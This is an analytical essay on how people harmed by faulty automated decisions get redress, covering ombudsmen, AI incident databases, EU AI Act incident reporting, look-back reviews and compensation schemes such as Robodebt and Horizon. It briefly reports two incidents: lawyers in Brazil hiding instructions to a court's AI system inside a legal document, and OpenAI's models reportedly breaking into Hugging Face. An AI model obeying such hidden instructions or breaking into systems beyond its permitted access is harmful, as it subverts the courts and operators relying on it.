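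A lack of technical staff seems to have mattered less, because nobody needed a data scientist to see what was wrong with averaging. In a paper written soon after the 2017 report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office observed that the department had changed how it found facts and the quality of information it was prepared to act on. Technical skill would matter much more with a model that had learned its rules from data. To find out whether the Dutch risk model penalised foreign nationality, an investigator would have had to test it, or at least know what to ask its builders.

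The Dutch ombudsman followed up repeatedly, but he could only ask again, so the government could take its time. The Australian follow-up in 2019 failed because it checked whether the department had carried out eight recommendations, none of which would have ended averaging. Re-examining a sample of debts might have revealed that many were still wrong.

### The case for leaving ombudsmen without binding powers

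Defenders of the traditional ombudsman, who can only recommend, argue that agencies speak more freely to someone who can't impose a penalty, and that binding rulings would bring in lawyers and delay. Such an ombudsman can also criticise things a court would have no reason to rule on. Anderson, for example, objected to cancellation letters that gave no detailed reasons and put review rights in small print.

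Agencies often do what ombudsmen recommend. The New South Wales revenue office changed its process, and Services Australia and the employment department have repaid hundreds of people. But a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that ombudsmen are effective, because agencies easily accept recommendations that cost little. The Robodebt department could agree to all eight of Glenn's recommendations without giving up its savings. The Dutch recommendation would have cost money and implied fault, and it stalled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Financial Remedies for Government wrongs* reports that an Australian investigation of how four agencies compensate people for their own mistakes found instances that were "defensive, passive, secretive, inconsistent and untimely".

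A reasonable compromise would let ombudsmen issue binding orders to repay individuals but only recommend changes to a whole system, with a deadline for a public reply. Ombudsmen should also be able to take a point of law to court themselves, so that an agency couldn't end the case by cancelling a debt, as the Australian government tried to do in Madeleine Masterton's case.

### A new AI ombudsman or stronger existing ones?

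The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged the UK government in 2023 to explore creating an AI ombudsman to help people affected by AI get redress. A 2024 bill from Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, would have required an independent dispute resolution service for people challenging automated decisions by public authorities, but it did not become law.

Other proposals focus more on expertise than on individual complaints. In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission asked for an AI safety commissioner, mainly to advise existing regulators and build their technical skills. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with power to monitor automated decision-making and audit its technical design, fairness, bias and ease of use.

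A dedicated AI ombudsman could hire specialists and notice the same product failing in several industries. But people often don't know that software was used in a decision, so they wouldn't know to complain there. The office would also have to establish that a case involved AI before accepting it, and agencies would have an incentive to dispute this. Most of the systems that ombudsmen have investigated were simple rule-based programs, which a narrow definition of AI might exclude. Understanding them mainly required knowledge of benefits law and how departments work, which existing ombudsmen already have.

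For public agencies, it therefore seems better to strengthen the existing ombudsman offices and give them a shared team of technical investigators with the right to test a system. The gap is larger in the private sector. A British bank customer like Nadia could ask the Financial Ombudsman Service to check whether the bank had used accurate data and treated her fairly, although the service is reluctant to tell a lender whom to lend to. Job applicants and tenants like Mary Louis often have no equivalent. New offices for recruitment and renting could charge a fee for each case, as the financial service does, but £650 is a lot for a landlord with two apartments. If a purchased score is at fault, its provider should pay the fee, since only the provider can fix the model.

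## Do incident databases help the people in them?

Incident databases collect failures of AI systems so that developers, regulators and researchers can avoid repeating them. An ombudsman's investigation, by contrast, can at best end with an apology or a payment to the people harmed. A man arrested after a false face match may have an entry in a database without knowing it.

The best documented incident database is the AI Incident Database, run by a US nonprofit. Anyone can submit a published report of a harm, and an editor decides whether to add it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. Editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system and at least one adequate source. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way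 without the AI, and whether it went beyond ordinary inconvenience. They don't investigate whether the source is right, so many incident titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

Requiring a specific event works better for car crashes than for faulty benefits systems. When a study reports a pattern but no identifiable cases, editors file it as an "issue", a hazard that nobody has yet tied to an event. The estimate that South Africa's grant system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million people might count only as an issue, while a news story about one of those people could become an incident.

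The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a heavily automated incident monitor. It draws on news articles, and an AI model summarises each event and explains why it counts as an incident. The OECD's definition of an incident, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes, covers a "series of events" as well as a single one. The monitor can therefore include continuing harm, such as the treatment of workers managed by a platform's algorithms. The OECD's common reporting framework sets out shared fields for describing incidents, so that records from different countries are comparable.

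AIAAIC, an independent repository, stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", so it can include simpler software too. But *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that AIAAIC defines an incident as a single "sudden" event, whereas Robodebt's debts built up over four years.

### What the records contain

The AI Incident Database had numbered its incidents up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026. It held a little over 750 when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The growth partly reflects how hard the editors have been looking. The 148 incidents added between May and July, for example, include a cluster from Kosovo that the database's editor found by searching the local press himself (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

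More than a third of those 148 incidents were scams or political influence operations. Only 13, or about 9%, were in the two groups closest to decisions about individuals: one on public-sector power and civil rights, the other on employment, pricing and profiling. These included two wrongful arrests after face matches, secret scores for job applicants, and layoffs at Meta that allegedly fell hardest on employees on protected leave. But they also included a military strike and alleged price-fixing at petrol stations, so the share about individual decisions was probably lower than 9%.

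The number of records is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. One of the 13 records covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, while a single wrongful arrest also gets its own record.

### Who is missing

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the harms that reached it, only one harm in 64 would enter the database.

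Some harms are much more likely than others to be recorded in an incident database. The paper gives the example of a US chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral. Slow, diffuse harms to marginalised people are the least likely to be recorded, in places where nobody keeps good records and organisations have reasons to stay quiet. Wrongly refused benefits fit most of that description, since the refusal arrives in a private letter and the agency has little reason to publicise its mistake.

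*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media, and that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the media cover. The number of articles attached to an incident doesn't measure public interest, because a single prolific submitter often adds most of them. One such submitter reported stopping the search when new articles had nothing to add or when time ran out.

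*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors, adds that the databases over-represent large AI companies in the English-speaking world. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that individual failures may also get less coverage as AI becomes routine. If so, the databases could stop recording automated refusals just as these become most common.

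The databases also seldom include accounts from the people harmed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from all three collections, and found no child's own account. Every record came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Atherton and McGregor let editors use a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence, but they rank it below official documents and journalism.

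Some entries are too vague to help anyone make a claim. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 23 incidents in the AI Incident Database whose deployer was listed as "unknown", one of the most common labels after Tesla, Facebook and Google. The paper also found inconsistent classifications and recommended regular audits. Under the database's current rules, editors should replace empty labels like "unknown" where they can and merge duplicate names for the same organisation. Duplicate entries across databases are harder to avoid. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both list a 2026 case in which lawyers in Brazil hid instructions to a court's AI system in a legal document, so researchers who combine the two collections have to check for overlaps.

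These gaps matter a great deal to anyone who treats a short list of incidents as evidence that a benefits or hiring system is safe, and less to a developer who wants examples of what can go wrong.

### What aviation and medicine do differently

The AI Incident Database's website compares it to similar databases in aviation and computer security. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

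The US created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Experienced aviation specialists read the reports, call people for details, remove their names and send out alerts. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

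Drug regulators combine voluntary and compulsory reports. In the US, doctors and patients may report a suspected side effect, while a drug company must report a serious and unexpected one within 15 days. The reports can reveal a danger that the trials missed. Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001 after reports of fatal muscle damage. But the reports can't show how common a side effect is, because many cases go unreported.

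Accident boards study fewer cases than incident databases do, but in much more depth. The US National Transportation Safety Board examines the wreckage, demands records and publishes a probable cause. It can only recommend changes, but the regulator can ground an aircraft. The board must keep victims' families informed about its investigation.

| | Who reports | Protection for the reporter | Who analyses the report | Who can order a change |
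|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Aviation staff | Anonymity and limited immunity | NASA's specialists | Aviation regulator |
| Drug side effects | Companies, doctors, patients | Confidentiality for patients and doctors | Drug regulator | Drug regulator |
| Accident board | Airlines and other operators | Limits on using its conclusions in lawsuits | Independent investigators | Aviation regulator |
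| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly from press reports | None | Editors using public sources | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | None in Article 73 | The provider, then an authority | Market surveillance authority |

The public AI databases have no equivalent of NASA's call back to the pilot, so their editors can't learn much that journalists haven't already found out. They can't ask for the model, its logs or the other decisions it made. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* mentions a confidential repository that MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, is developing, which might attract reports that companies would never publish. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, explains that the AI Incident Database needs sustaining funds and is trying a partnership with companies that sell AI safety and compliance services. Partners get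 early access to the data and direct input into how the database develops, while people harmed by AI have no comparable say.

### Compulsory reports under Article 73

Article 73 of the EU AI Act is closer to the drug model. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where it happened. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or the deployer learning of the incident. The deadline is ten days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks EU law in a way that harms people across several member states.

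A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". The last category covers most AI decisions, but the European Commission interprets it narrowly in its draft guidance. Only breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" would be reportable (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). Examples in the guidance include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity, a credit score that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

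The Dutch childcare model would probably have qualified, because it treated foreign nationality as a risk factor for thousands of parents. Nadia's loan refusal would not have qualified, because one refusal isn't large-scale, although the draft uses a wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm. If the same bug had put paid-off loans into 50,000 files, the scale would be large enough, but somebody would still have to conclude that the inaccurate records broke a law protecting fundamental rights. The provider would be the first to consider that question, and it would have to report itself.

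The Commission wants the filter because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. This concern is fair, given how many wrong credit decisions there must be. But the guidance also describes Article 73 as an early warning system for spotting harmful patterns, and aviation specialists find patterns by reading many minor reports. If companies report only large-scale breaches, the authority will hear about a pattern after the provider has found it, or not at all.

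Deployers also have duties because they see the outcomes. Under the draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider within 24 hours, and then the authority. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the causes, and the draft gives changes to log files as a possible example. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them.

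Neither Article 73 nor the draft guidance requires anyone to tell the affected person. News of the incident can pass from the deployer to the provider, the market surveillance authority, a rights body and the Commission while the applicant still thinks the refusal was correct. A rights body might choose to contact her, and other parts of the Act give her some rights, but she has to know enough to use them.

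The duty also doesn't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers amended the Act that July. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reporting now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It doesn't name Article 73, the reporting duty, among the postponed provisions, but providers have no high-risk systems to report on until the classification rules apply. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft.

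A separate reporting duty covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and companies are already reporting to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, report that OpenAI told the office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. That incident concerned computer security, and OpenAI had also disclosed it publicly. The provider of a bank's lending model has less reason to volunteer that the model misjudged thousands of borrowers.

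### From an entry to a remedy

There seems to be no documented case of an entry in one of these databases leading to a corrected decision or a payment. Editors need a published source before they can add a case, and by then the affected person has often already found a lawyer or a journalist. Police in Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, for example, allegedly based on a face match, and her case entered the AI Incident Database in 2026. If a company later pays compensation, editors can log the payment as a "response" to the incident.

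An entry could still help someone else. A searchable list of complaints could have shown Horizon's subpostmasters that others had similar ones. The AI Incident Database links "variants", which are separate events involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm. A lawyer could use those links to look for a pattern, or use a dated entry to argue that a company should have known about a fault. The entry records only an allegation, so the lawyer would need the underlying documents to prove it.

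The other victims would be harder to find, because editors usually describe them as a group, such as "women job applicants", and leave out names that add nothing to the account. This protects people who never asked to be in a database, but it also prevents anyone from using the entries to contact them.

### Should learning and redress be separate?

The argument for separating safety investigations from penalties and damages claims is that people will be more candid. A pilot who expects a fine or a lawsuit may not mention that she misread an instrument. In the US, lawyers can't use a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a claim for damages. The same reasoning would apply to a caseworker who notices that the benefits software keeps misreading payslips, or an engineer who remembers skipping a test. Both could lose their jobs for reporting problems that no applicant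 could discover.

The argument is weaker for companies. A pilot has a strong reason to want a hazard fixed, because she may be on the next flight. A lender that wrongly refuses good borrowers loses some business but is in no danger, and an agency that wrongly demands repayments may even gain money. Confidentiality alone is unlikely to make such an organisation report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has assured providers of general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance doesn't stop an affected person from suing over the harm.

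One argument for joining reporting to redress is that lessons from incidents help only future applicants. Michigan's claimants had 30 days to appeal. If a regulator had known about the false fraud findings and told only the software's provider, the agency might have fixed the program while thousands of people lost their right to challenge the findings already made against them.

But a report that leads to compensation gives a company a reason to hide the fault. Suppose people have lost a total of C, and a company that reports the fault has to repay them. If it stays silent, there is a chance q that the fault comes out anyway, and then it pays C plus a penalty P. Reporting is cheaper only if:

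P > C × (1 − q) / q

If an error cost 2,000 people €500 each, repaying them costs the company €1 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty on top of repayment must exceed €9 million for reporting to save the company money. With a 50% chance, it must exceed only €1 million. The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, but it suggests that a duty to report and repay will work badly where faults are easy to hide.

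Protecting employees who report faults would make discovery more likely, so the best arrangement is probably to keep what staff say confidential while leaving the company liable for what its system did. In accident law, similarly, claimants cannot use the board's analysis in damages claims, but they can use much of the factual evidence. The US took a comparable approach to vaccines in 1986, when one law required doctors to report certain reactions and created a compensation programme. Families must claim separately from the doctor's report, but they do not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

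AI incident reporting lacks a duty to tell the people affected. EU data protection law already requires organisations to tell people about a data breach likely to put them at high risk. Article 73 of the AI Act could include a similar rule, with the deployer sending the notice because it has the addresses. Fifteen days is often too soon to know whose decisions a fault changed, and a vague early warning could alarm people who lost nothing. The notice could wait until the provider's investigation has identified the fault, provided the period for appealing starts only when the notice arrives.

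## How can everyone hit by the same error be found and repaid?

A deployer must identify the people whose decisions a fault changed before it can notify them. This search is called a look-back review, and a computer can do most of it because software repeats its mistakes.

Suppose the paid-off car loan in Nadia's file came from a fault in the program that imports her bank's loan records. For eight months the program listed repaid loans as outstanding. The bank made 200,000 lending decisions in that time, and 12 people complained. Its review would go like this:

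1. Fix the fault and establish when it began and ended.
2. Search the log for the decisions it touched. The bank finds 6,000 applicants with a repaid loan wrongly listed as outstanding.
3. Re-run those 6,000 decisions with the correct figure and everything else unchanged, including the version of the model and the cut-off that applied on the day.
4. List the decisions that change. In this case 1,500 refusals become approvals.
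5. Have people check the list, because an applicant may have had another reason for refusal that the model didn't handle, such as a forged payslip.
6. Notify the people affected and repay them.

Complaints alone would have corrected at most 12 of the 1,500 decisions, or 0.8%. The human part of the work is manageable, because checking 1,500 files at 15 minutes each takes 375 hours, or about ten weeks for one person. Reading all 200,000 files at that pace would take 50,000 hours.

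The bank should first re-run the 6,000 decisions with the wrong figures still in place. If it doesn't get its original results back, its records are incomplete and it can't tell which changes come from the correction. It should also compare loan terms as well as approvals, since some of the other 4,500 applicants got a loan but paid a higher rate because their debts looked larger.

A correction can also leave people worse off. If the program had dropped debts that were still owed from some files, the re-run would list customers the bank should have refused. The bank can fairly leave those loans in place, since the customers had no part in the mistake and have planned around the money.

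A log also records only people who applied, so re-running the logged cases would miss anyone who stopped applying when South Africa changed its grant rules.

### What the deployer has to keep

For each decision, the bank needs a record of the inputs as they stood at the time, the versions of the model and of the software that prepared the data, the cut-off, the output, the final decision, and any changes staff made and why. Someone may have corrected the customer's file since the decision, so the bank can't rely on the current version for the inputs. The bank also needs a way to contact the person.

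Storing the log costs little, since 200,000 records of ten kilobytes each fit in two gigabytes. Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping it, because it holds financial details of people the bank turned away. The bank can limit access to the log and delete it once the time for claims has passed. Deleting it sooner would shield the bank from claims at least as much as it would protect the applicants' privacy.

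Banks replace their models regularly. If the bank archived the old version together with the software it ran on, it can still re-run old decisions. Running Nadia's application through the new model would only show whether she qualifies under today's rules. Without the old model, the bank could use the new one to decide which files people should read first, or train a rough copy of the old one on the logged decisions, but neither method is accurate enough to conclude that someone was unaffected by the error. A deployer that buys its model should have a contract requiring the provider to keep retired versions in working order.

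A language model can answer differently each time it reads the same file, so one re-run proves little. If a language model had refused Nadia, the bank could run her file 20 times with the wrong debt figure and 20 times with the right one. If the model refuses her 18 times with the wrong figure and twice with the right one, the error is very probably why she was refused. If it refuses her 11 times with the wrong figure and 9 times with the right one, the error made little difference, but the decision was close to random, which is a good reason for a person to decide it afresh. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true refusal rate is 50%. Providers also withdraw old versions of their models, so the bank should keep the full instructions and the original answer as well as the applicant's data.

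An agency can't re-run its decisions when the correct rule needs information that nobody collected. A lawful Robodebt calculation required fortnightly earnings, which the Australian welfare department often didn't have. The department couldn't tell who had been overpaid, so in 2020 the government promised to refund every debt that relied on income averaging.

### Cancelling decisions in bulk

In 2012 Annie Dookhan, a chemist who tested drugs at a state laboratory in Boston, admitted that she had recorded some samples as drugs without testing them. She had worked on tens of thousands of cases, and nobody could tell which results were false. Courts at first heard challenges one at a time, and four years later most of the convictions still stood. In January 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts declined to dismiss them all outright and instead gave prosecutors 90 days to list the convictions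 they were prepared to defend with other evidence. Prosecutors listed a few hundred, and that April the court dismissed more than 21,000 cases.

Under the order, convictions were thrown out unless prosecutors acted to keep them, whereas defendants had previously had to come forward to challenge them. The order did not return anyone's money, but in 2022 the state agreed to pay up to $14 million to refund fines and fees from these cases and from those involving a second disgraced chemist.

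The drug defendants whom Houston's integrity unit helped to clear were easier to identify, because each had a later laboratory result. That result served the same purpose as a re-run, though courts still cleared people individually. In a different Houston scandal, a state laboratory technician who had worked on nearly 5,000 cases had faked a result. In 2014 Texas's highest criminal court eased the burden on defendants in such cases. If a defendant showed that the technician who tested his evidence had deliberately faked results in other cases at around the same time, in a way that could have affected that evidence, the state had to show that the test in his case was sound. The defendant still had to show that the test had mattered to his conviction.

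Where the records allow it, re-running the decisions is better than cancelling them all, because it separates the 1,500 wrong refusals from the 4,500 decisions that would have been the same without the error. If a re-run isn't possible, cancelling the whole batch seems fairer than asking each person to prove an error that the organisation can't trace itself. Bulk cancellation suits accusations and debts better than refusals. Cancelling a debt puts the person back in her earlier position, but a bank that cancelled 6,000 loan decisions still wouldn't know whom to lend to.

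Courts began quashing convictions from the Horizon affair individually in December 2020, and 111 people cleared this way registered for compensation. The UK Parliament then quashed the remaining relevant convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without hearings, through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. By October 2025 the Ministry of Justice had identified 611 people in England and Wales whom the Act had cleared, according to the National Audit Office's *Government’s compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026).

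Critics objected that Parliament was overruling the courts and would exonerate some people who had stolen. The government accepted that risk and made claimants sign a statement that they were innocent before it paid them. The Act doesn't cover the Department for Work and Pensions' prosecutions of about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud, which the Post Office supported. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that critics find the department's own review too slow.

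### Looking for errors that nobody has noticed

All these reviews began with a known fault. Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus have proposed a way to look for wrong decisions without one. They trained a model on records of California parole hearings to predict the board's decisions. The prediction approximates what most commissioners would do with the same case, so a decision far from it deserves review. If the model predicts a 90% chance of release and the board refuses the prisoner, he may have had an unusually strict panel.

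Most of the flagged decisions may still be right. Suppose 2% of 100,000 decisions are wrong, and the screen flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones:

| | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Right decisions | 98,000 | 4,900 |
| All decisions | 100,000 | 6,100 |

Four in five flags are false alarms, but reviewers who read 6,100 files at random would expect to find only about 122 errors, so the screen helps them find roughly ten times as many errors in the same time. A flag should only start a review, because an unusual decision may be a careful one. For example, a doctor who noticed that the vegan patient had thalassemia and overruled the model would look like an outlier.

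The screen's larger weakness is that it treats the usual decision as the standard. A model trained on Robodebt's debts would not have flagged income averaging as unusual. The method therefore works best where many officials make the final decisions. For a fully automated system, a deployer could train the screen on decisions staff made before automation, or on decisions an independent tribunal has corrected.

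### What happened after four admissions

Once the authorities had admitted the failures in Robodebt, MiDAS, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Horizon, repair took very different lengths of time.

| | Admission | First repair on a large scale | Later payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2019 | Refunds from July 2020, without an application; A$746 million in all | Settlements of A$112 million (2020) and A$475 million (2025) |
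| MiDAS | 2016 | Recheck of fraud findings; refunds of about $21 million | Settlement of $20 million (2022) |
| Dutch benefits | 2019 | €30,000 payments from 2021, on application | Compensation for further losses, still under way |
| Horizon | 2019 | Offers from March 2021, on application | £1,666 million across all schemes by July 2026 |

Australia and Michigan could refund people fairly quickly because their own files showed what each person had paid. But a refund doesn't compensate for a lost home or months of fear, and people had to sue for anything more. Michigan fought the main damages case for seven years and settled only after its Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for denying them a fair process.

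Two of the early settlements proved inadequate. The first Robodebt settlement came to about A$280 each for some 400,000 people, before legal costs. Lawyers sought to reopen it after the royal commission exposed what officials had known, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The 555 subpostmasters who beat the Post Office in 2019 settled for £42.75 million, most of which went to the company that had funded their lawsuit. The settlement was "full and final", so they couldn't use the scheme the Post Office then opened for everyone else. In 2022 the government announced a separate scheme for them. Both groups settled before an inquiry had established the facts, and their claims later turned out to be worth more.

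Horizon payments were slow for years and then increased sharply. The schemes had paid about £263 million by July 2024, more than four and a half years after the settlement. By 31 July 2026 they had paid £1.666 billion to over 13,300 claimants, according to the business department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). In October, *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that the total had passed £1.7 billion and that 87% of claims were settled. People who were wrongly prosecuted have until next summer to apply.

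Dutch officials had assessed some 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains written answers from the junior minister responsible, reports that the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. After a full assessment, they received at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average. The minister, Sandra Palmen, is the former legal adviser whose 2017 advice to compensate parents was not followed.

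About 20,000 parents have also claimed for further losses, such as damage to their health or career, and only 3,300 of them had finished by March 2026. One of the two routes for these claims, through the foundation Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 deadline, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). By October the government expected to miss that deadline, and Palmen estimated that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

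### Applying or being paid automatically

A scheme that waits for applications will miss some of the people who never appealed. The Post Office expected a few hundred claims to its Horizon Shortfall Scheme, which is for subpostmasters who had neither been convicted nor joined the lawsuit. It had 4,267 eligible claims by the end of October 2024 and 12,463 by the end of January 2026. The Post Office introduced a fixed offer of £75,000 in March 2024, but claims rose markedly only from about November that year, when it was posting 19,700 letters about the offer. This suggests that the letters mattered a great deal, though they might have achieved less without a simple offer.

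People may also be afraid to apply. The Windrush Compensation Scheme is for long-settled UK residents, many of them from the Caribbean, who lost jobs, homes or health care because they couldn't prove they were in the country legally. In the scheme's first year, applications fell from around 200 a month to fewer than 50. The Home Office, which caused the harm and runs the scheme, found that some people feared that applying would lead to immigration enforcement.

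Automatic payment avoids these problems, but only for losses that appear in the organisation's records. Nadia's bank can tell from its records that it wrongly refused her, but not that she then borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. It makes sense to pay recorded losses without an application and invite claims for the rest. Asking people to prove that the error affected them works badly, as it did with the Australian jobseekers whose payments had been unlawfully cancelled.

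Quick screening can also leave people out. The Dutch authorities used a rapid first check to pay €30,000 each to parents with the clearest cases. The check missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. It was still worth having, because thousands of families got money sooner and parents who failed it could still be accepted after the full assessment.

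### Fixed sums and individual assessment

All the UK schemes that the National Audit Office examined now use fixed sums or set ranges of payment for at least some claims. A Horizon claimant who accepts a fixed sum has to prove only identity and eligibility, while a full assessment may require medical records, tax history and a forensic accountant's report. The difference in time is large:

| Scheme | Fixed sum | Time for a fixed sum | Time for a full assessment | Average award after full assessment |
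|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | £75,000 | 95 working days | 247 working days | £58,000 |
| Scheme for the 2019 litigants | £75,000 | 24 working days | 147 working days | £724,262 |

The times are measured from receipt of a claim, which for litigants meant a claim with all its evidence. A full assessment for a litigant took an average of 521 working days from registration, or about two years. The £58,000 average includes awards made before the fixed sum was introduced. The Post Office has since topped up lower settlements to £75,000.

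People with large losses were more likely to ask for an assessment, so the litigants' average doesn't mean that someone who took £75,000 gave up £650,000. But some people probably settled for too little. On the shortfall scheme, assessed awards above £75,000 averaged £226,000, and 73% of the people paid had taken the fixed sum. Claimants could get funded legal advice only after they received an assessed offer, so many chose the fixed sum without a lawyer. In October 2025 the government announced an appeal process, with funded legal advice, for people who had accepted the fixed sum (*Government responds to Horizon Inquiry report recommendations*).

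The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) records that the inquiry wanted "full and fair" redress to mean roughly what a civil court would award. A flat sum can't meet that standard for everyone, but it can be a reasonable minimum if people can reject it safely. The government accepted two of the inquiry's proposals that make rejection safer. Claimants on two of the schemes who ask for an assessment instead can return to the fixed sum within three months of their first offer, and anyone who appeals to the independent panel keeps the earlier offer if the panel's figure is lower.

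The Dutch government reached a similar answer after trying several routes for compensating further losses. In January 2025 the Van Dam committee advised it to keep two routes and use one generous set of fixed amounts in both. The government adopted this and added an individual calculation for complicated losses, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026). Fixed amounts set the payment for each kind of harm, but someone still has to establish what happened to the family. That may be why the foundation remains slow. It needs about 120 full-time damage analysts to reach its planned output, and the government has abandoned an earlier target of 14,000 settlements a year as unrealistic.

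Most AI errors cost people much less than a false conviction, so a fixed payment should be enough in more cases. Nadia's bank could send each of the 1,500 people €300, or €450,000 in all, offer them the loan they should have had, and let anyone who lost more claim the difference.

### Who decides and who helps

Of the seven UK schemes, only the one for people infected by contaminated blood is run at arm's length from the organisation responsible for the harm. The business department took over the newer Horizon schemes partly because subpostmasters preferred it to the Post Office. But the department owns the Post Office, and campaigners want the schemes to be more independent of both. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, argues that the claims process has been slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers. Both the inquiry and the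 National Audit Office have recommended a permanent public body for compensation. The government saw the advantages but thought it couldn't set one up in time to take over the existing schemes.

A permanent body would also keep the expertise gained from each scheme. The shortfall scheme opened in 2020 with no fixed sum and little legal help, and later schemes copied the corrections made to it. Starting from nothing each time would be especially wasteful for AI errors, because the next failure may be in a different department or company.

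Interim payments let people hold out for a fair offer. Without them, someone about to lose her home may accept a poor offer because she can't wait. Under the Horizon scheme for people the 2024 Act cleared, claimants receive £200,000 on acceptance and another £250,000 if they choose a full assessment. A litigant who disputes an offer gets 80% of it in the meantime.

Legal help and appeals matter because first offers are often too low. By January 2026, 43% of the litigants whose claims were finalised had challenged their initial offer, and all of them had lawyers. Campaigners told the National Audit Office that some people who successfully challenged offers on the Horizon schemes had received ten times the first offer. These may be extreme cases, and the department expects the two sides to value losses differently. Only 6% of the litigants' settled claims needed the independent panel, so most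 disputes ended in negotiation.

The Dutch appeal system has not kept up with objections, and 8,703 were waiting at the end of 2025. Courts had issued 17,937 orders for the compensation agency to decide by a set date, and the agency had missed the date in 14,083 cases (79%). The agency must pay penalties for late decisions, which also take up staff time. Among parents surveyed about their objections in late 2025, 41% gave the process a failing mark.

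### Cost and overpayment

Legal fees for administering the Horizon schemes had reached £126.1 million by 30 June 2026, including £1.1 million for a scheme covering Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program. The business department's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) lists a further £56.5 million for claimants' lawyers and experts. Together, these costs equal about £11 for every £100 paid in compensation.

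Administrative legal costs were equivalent to 26% of compensation under the scheme for people whose convictions the courts had overturned. They were only 1% for people the Act cleared, all of whom had taken a fixed £600,000 by January 2026. The comparison exaggerates the saving because the older scheme had to work out how to value losses before there was a fixed sum, but start-up costs alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even so, the department pays lawyers £30,000 to support each fixed-sum claim under the newer scheme, which seems a lot for a claim that requires little proof.

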